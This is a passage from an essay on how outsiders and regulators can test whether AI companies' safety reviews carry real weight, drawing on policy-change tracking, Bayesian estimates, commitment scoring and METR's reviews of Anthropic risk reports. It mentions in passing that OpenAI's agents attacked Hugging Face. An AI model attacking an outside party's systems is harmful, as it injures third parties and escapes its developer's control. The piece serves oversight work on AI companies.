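The easiest way to start is to check policy texts for changes. Open Terms Archive, a public project, has recorded 56 policy texts from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, so anyone can compare versions. The Midas Project tracks changes to safety policies on its Watchtower dashboard. If a company narrows its definition of a risky launch, fewer launches may be reaching the reviewers, and if it changes "must" to "may", the reviewers' objections may count for less.

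Some threshold changes improve a review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on its updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may revise a threshold because the old one measured the wrong thing, or because a model was about to cross it. The stated reason and the timing help outsiders tell which.

A company can also change how staff interpret a policy without changing the text, so an unchanged policy is not very reassuring. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework every year, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that by September 2026 the text still did not reflect that the safety committee now belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also planned to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level, but it rated Astra critical before making the update. Staff may have reviewed the text and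 decided to leave it, but if so, they overlooked the company's own restructuring.

Missing or late reports can mean that the review team is too small or that managers no longer treat its work as urgent. xAI published its first fairly complete safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The draft it published in February was, according to Gallagher, largely placeholders, which shows how a company can appear to meet a deadline without doing the work. But a late report can be a good sign if staff are still investigating something serious.

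Departures and shrinking teams suggest that reviews are thinly staffed. When senior people leave, it may instead mean that reviewers have been losing arguments. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The timing does not show why he left, and safety specialists get plenty of good offers elsewhere. Headcounts are easy to inflate, because a company can count engineers who spend an hour a week on safety. Outsiders can learn more from how long a senior post stayed empty and whether the replacement has the same authority.

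The time between final testing and release shows whether reviewers could still have changed anything. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. For the next version, METR (2026) recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before its release on November 9. A gap that long leaves more time to act on bad results, but METR had tested an early snapshot, and the model could have changed before release. A company could exploit this by starting a nominal review early, on a version it plans to replace. A short gap may be harmless if the update is small. The best figure to ask for is the number of days between the reviewers' first access to a nearly final model and its launch.

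The most direct public evidence that a safety review affects decisions is a release that the company delayed or changed because of it. A long record with no such releases suggests that the reviewers have lost the power to stop a release, or that they see products too late to use it.

### What a count of changed releases can tell

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an outsider could learn from such a record. Suppose a working review changes 20% of releases and a hollow one changes 2%, each release is independent of the others, and outsiders hear about every change. Before looking at the record, an observer puts the chance that the review is hollow at 30%.

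The company then makes 12 releases and changes none of them. A working review would produce that record about 6.9% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times), and a hollow one about 78.5% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times). Bayes' rule combines these figures with the observer's starting estimate:

(0.30 × 0.785) ÷ (0.30 × 0.785 + 0.70 × 0.069) ≈ 0.83

The observer should now put the chance of a hollow review at about 83%. The same method produces very different estimates if the company changed one or two releases.

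| Releases changed, out of 12 | Chance of this record if the review works | Chance if it is hollow | Resulting chance that it is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 78.5% | 83% |
| One | 20.6% | 19.2% | 29% |
| Two | 28.3% | 2.2% | 3% |

An observer can learn almost nothing from a single change, because both kinds of review produce exactly one change about a fifth of the time. Two changes in 50 releases would raise the chance that the review is hollow to about 99%, so Kolter's two requests for delay are hard to interpret without knowing the total number of releases.

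The result also depends heavily on how often a working review is assumed to change a release. Product teams that respect their reviewers may fix problems before the review, so a working review might change only 5% of releases. Twelve unchanged releases would then raise the probability that the review is hollow from 30% to just 38%. An outsider who ignored this could mistake an effective review for a hollow one.

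A company can mislead observers in the other direction by staging minor changes. If it arranged harmless edits to 15% of releases, finding changes in two of 12 releases would leave the estimate at about 31%, almost where it started. Observers should therefore count only changes that reduced a specific risk, such as removing a feature or retraining the model, and not changes such as rewording a warning.

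Companies also choose what to disclose. If a company never publishes the changes its reviewers require, outsiders will see no changes whether or not the review works, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Releases also aren't fully independent of each other. Reviewers might require no changes to a dozen small updates because they had already examined the underlying model thoroughly. That would be much weaker evidence of a hollow review than if they had required no changes to a dozen new products.

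An estimate of 83% could justify demanding the review files, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that the company had broken its mandate.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Outsiders can also score a company's disclosures against everything it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 companies that had made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, most of them in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole group discussed any disagreements.

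The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed about a year after most of the others. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins, so the vague wording of the commitments left much to their judgement.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not show that the company did nothing. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

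High marks can be misleading too. Companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers chose to credit useful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

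For judging a safety review, the indicator for an empowered trust and safety team matters much more than the total score, which shows investors very little about whether anyone at the company could stop a launch. To meet the indicator, a company had to name such a team and give it adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and the chatbot company Inflection did so, partly because they had built safety assessments into their process before launch. OpenAI did not, although it had the highest total score.

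Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest a public report six months later. An enforcer could write both into a mandate, which would make this kind of scoring much more informative.

### Comparing the company's claims with other evidence

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks over time whether models from OpenAI and DeepSeek refuse to discuss each of more than 400 social issues. The researchers found that this outside testing could detect unannounced changes in company policy.

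The same approach would work for safety. A tester could send a chatbot the same set of risky requests every week and look for sudden changes. If harmful answers became more common after a supposedly minor update, the developer may have skipped the review or given the reviewers too little information. The tester should keep some requests secret so that the developer cannot train for them. The results would still be uncertain, because answers vary by chance and the tester may be using settings that ordinary users never see.

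Incident reports show which dangers the reviewers missed or never had a chance to consider. A company can keep its total low by defining an incident narrowly, so outsiders need the definition as well as the number. A rising total may only mean that the company has improved its monitoring and is finding more incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. If outsiders punished every such disclosure, companies would learn to publish less.

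Anthropic's August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. During those months, an employee could have said in good faith that the safeguard was working, so it is worth checking a company's claims even when nobody suspects it of lying.

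Court records are often the best source on whether managers overruled their reviewers, because they can include sworn testimony and messages not written for the public. The account of Twitter Blue launching without the usual review came from sworn testimony. A company can keep such evidence private by settling early or having documents sealed. Lawsuits also tend to focus on a company's worst decisions, and an alarming message may come from an unusually bad week.

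Whistleblowers can describe pressure that was never put in writing, such as a manager asking a reviewer to soften an objection. Companies can discourage employees from speaking out with confidentiality agreements or the threat of dismissal, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a review was sound. A whistleblower may also have seen only part of a decision, or have an unrelated grievance. An account is much stronger if someone from another team confirms it or a dated document supports it.

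### METR's checks on Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice compared Anthropic's published account of one risk, that AI might take over much of AI research, with information from inside the company. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, so these comparisons did not test a mandated review, but an enforcer could use the same method.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had a small sample and loosely framed questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A weak review can still reach the right conclusion, so outsiders should examine its reasoning even when the product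 turns out to be safe.

The second comparison concerned the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

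Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with 1.97, and according to its private report, the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A small difference in wording could therefore have hidden a development that Anthropic's own policy treated as important.

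People who see only public information can miss what is happening inside an AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its old pace. Data on unreleased models made that argument untenable. Outside testers with access to developers' systems, including METR (2026), have also found gaps in monitoring coverage that public documents did not show.

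Using this kind of access takes a lot of staff time. To examine one kind of risk at one company, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly six months of work for one person.

The public still has to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but could not show them the evidence. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models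 itself. An enforcer with a legal right to the evidence would not have to accept those limits.

### Evidence that an enforcer can compel

The review files should show whether reviewers changed anything, if the enforcer chooses which files to read. It should draw them at random from a complete list of launches, including those the company exempted from review. Thirty files are usually enough to expose a common fault. If one launch in five reached the reviewers too late for them to change it, the chance that a random sample of 30 would miss all such launches is about 0.1%. For a fault that affects one launch in 20, that chance is about 21%, so the enforcer would need a larger sample.

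Each review file should contain the product plan from before the review, the reviewers' comments and the version that launched. If the plans and the launched products match in file after file, despite serious comments, the reviewers have probably lost their influence. If the comments are nearly identical for very different products, the reviewers are probably filling in forms rather than using judgement. Staff could write or improve the files afterwards, so the enforcer should also demand the edit history. A file may be thin because colleagues settled the problem in conversation.

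Unannounced checks make it harder for a company to prepare its evidence. An enforcer could have independent testers repeat one of the company's safety tests on the public version of a model, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. The testers should use ordinary accounts, because a company that recognised the testers could give them safer answers. A much worse result might mean that reviewers had seen only the company's best results, but the company may also have updated the model since its own test. The enforcer could also ask without notice for the file on a launch due that week.

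Confidential interviews are the best way to find out whether reviewers still feel able to object. The enforcer could ask reviewers and product engineers separately to describe the last launch that a review changed. If neither group can think of one, the review is probably hollow, unless the engineers can describe problems they fixed early because they expected a reviewer to object. Companies can coach employees or send a lawyer to sit in, so the enforcer should choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room and include former employees. Junior staff may not know about disputes that executives settled, and former staff may have grievances, so the enforcer should check their accounts against the files.

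Written questions take fewer resources than any of these methods. When METR tested GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An enforcer could have a named executive sign the answers, making that executive personally responsible for any false ones.

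The terms of access largely determine what an outside reviewer can check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review with that level of access can find flaws in an argument but can do little to check the facts behind it.

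Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October 2026 it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, in Japanese). A company that can offer these terms voluntarily will find it hard to argue that an enforcer's reviewer should get less.

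Redactions need a separate rule. A reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind. Anthropic gave METR both drafts of its report for an earlier review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted.

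### What to request

Anyone can ask a company for the items marked "anyone" below, though it may refuse. The others usually require an enforcer, a court order or a clause in the mandate. Several of the public items resemble disclosures that Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to make, including figures for the committee's resources that outsiders can compare from year to year.

| Who can ask | Request | Worrying answer |
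|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Every version of the safety policy, with dates and reasons for changes | The company relaxed a rule just before a model would have broken it |
| Anyone | The number of launches that got a full review, a short review or none | Exemptions grow much faster than launches |
| Anyone | Every launch that reviewers delayed or altered, and what changed | Only the wording of warnings changed |
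| Anyone | The dates when reviewers got a nearly final model, when the company announced the launch and when it launched | The announcement came before the reviewers had access |
| Anyone | The reviewers' number, seniority, budget and computing power | A general description without figures |
| Anyone | The definition of a serious incident, the total, and when reviewers heard of each one | Reviewers learned of an incident from the press |
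| Enforcer | A complete list of launches and at least 30 random files, including exempted launches | Missing files, or edits made after launch |
| Enforcer | The plan before review, the reviewers' comments and the launched version | Serious objections but no changes or explanation |
| Enforcer | The full internal risk report beside the public one | The public version is more reassuring |
| Enforcer | A repeat of a recent safety test, without notice, on the public model | Much worse results that an update cannot explain |
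| Enforcer | Private interviews with reviewers, engineers and former staff | Nobody can recall a launch that the review changed or a problem that a team fixed because of it |
| Enforcer | Written answers signed by a named executive | Answers that describe policies but not what staff did |
| Enforcer | The outside reviewer's own statement on whether redactions affected the conclusions | The company will not let the reviewer comment |
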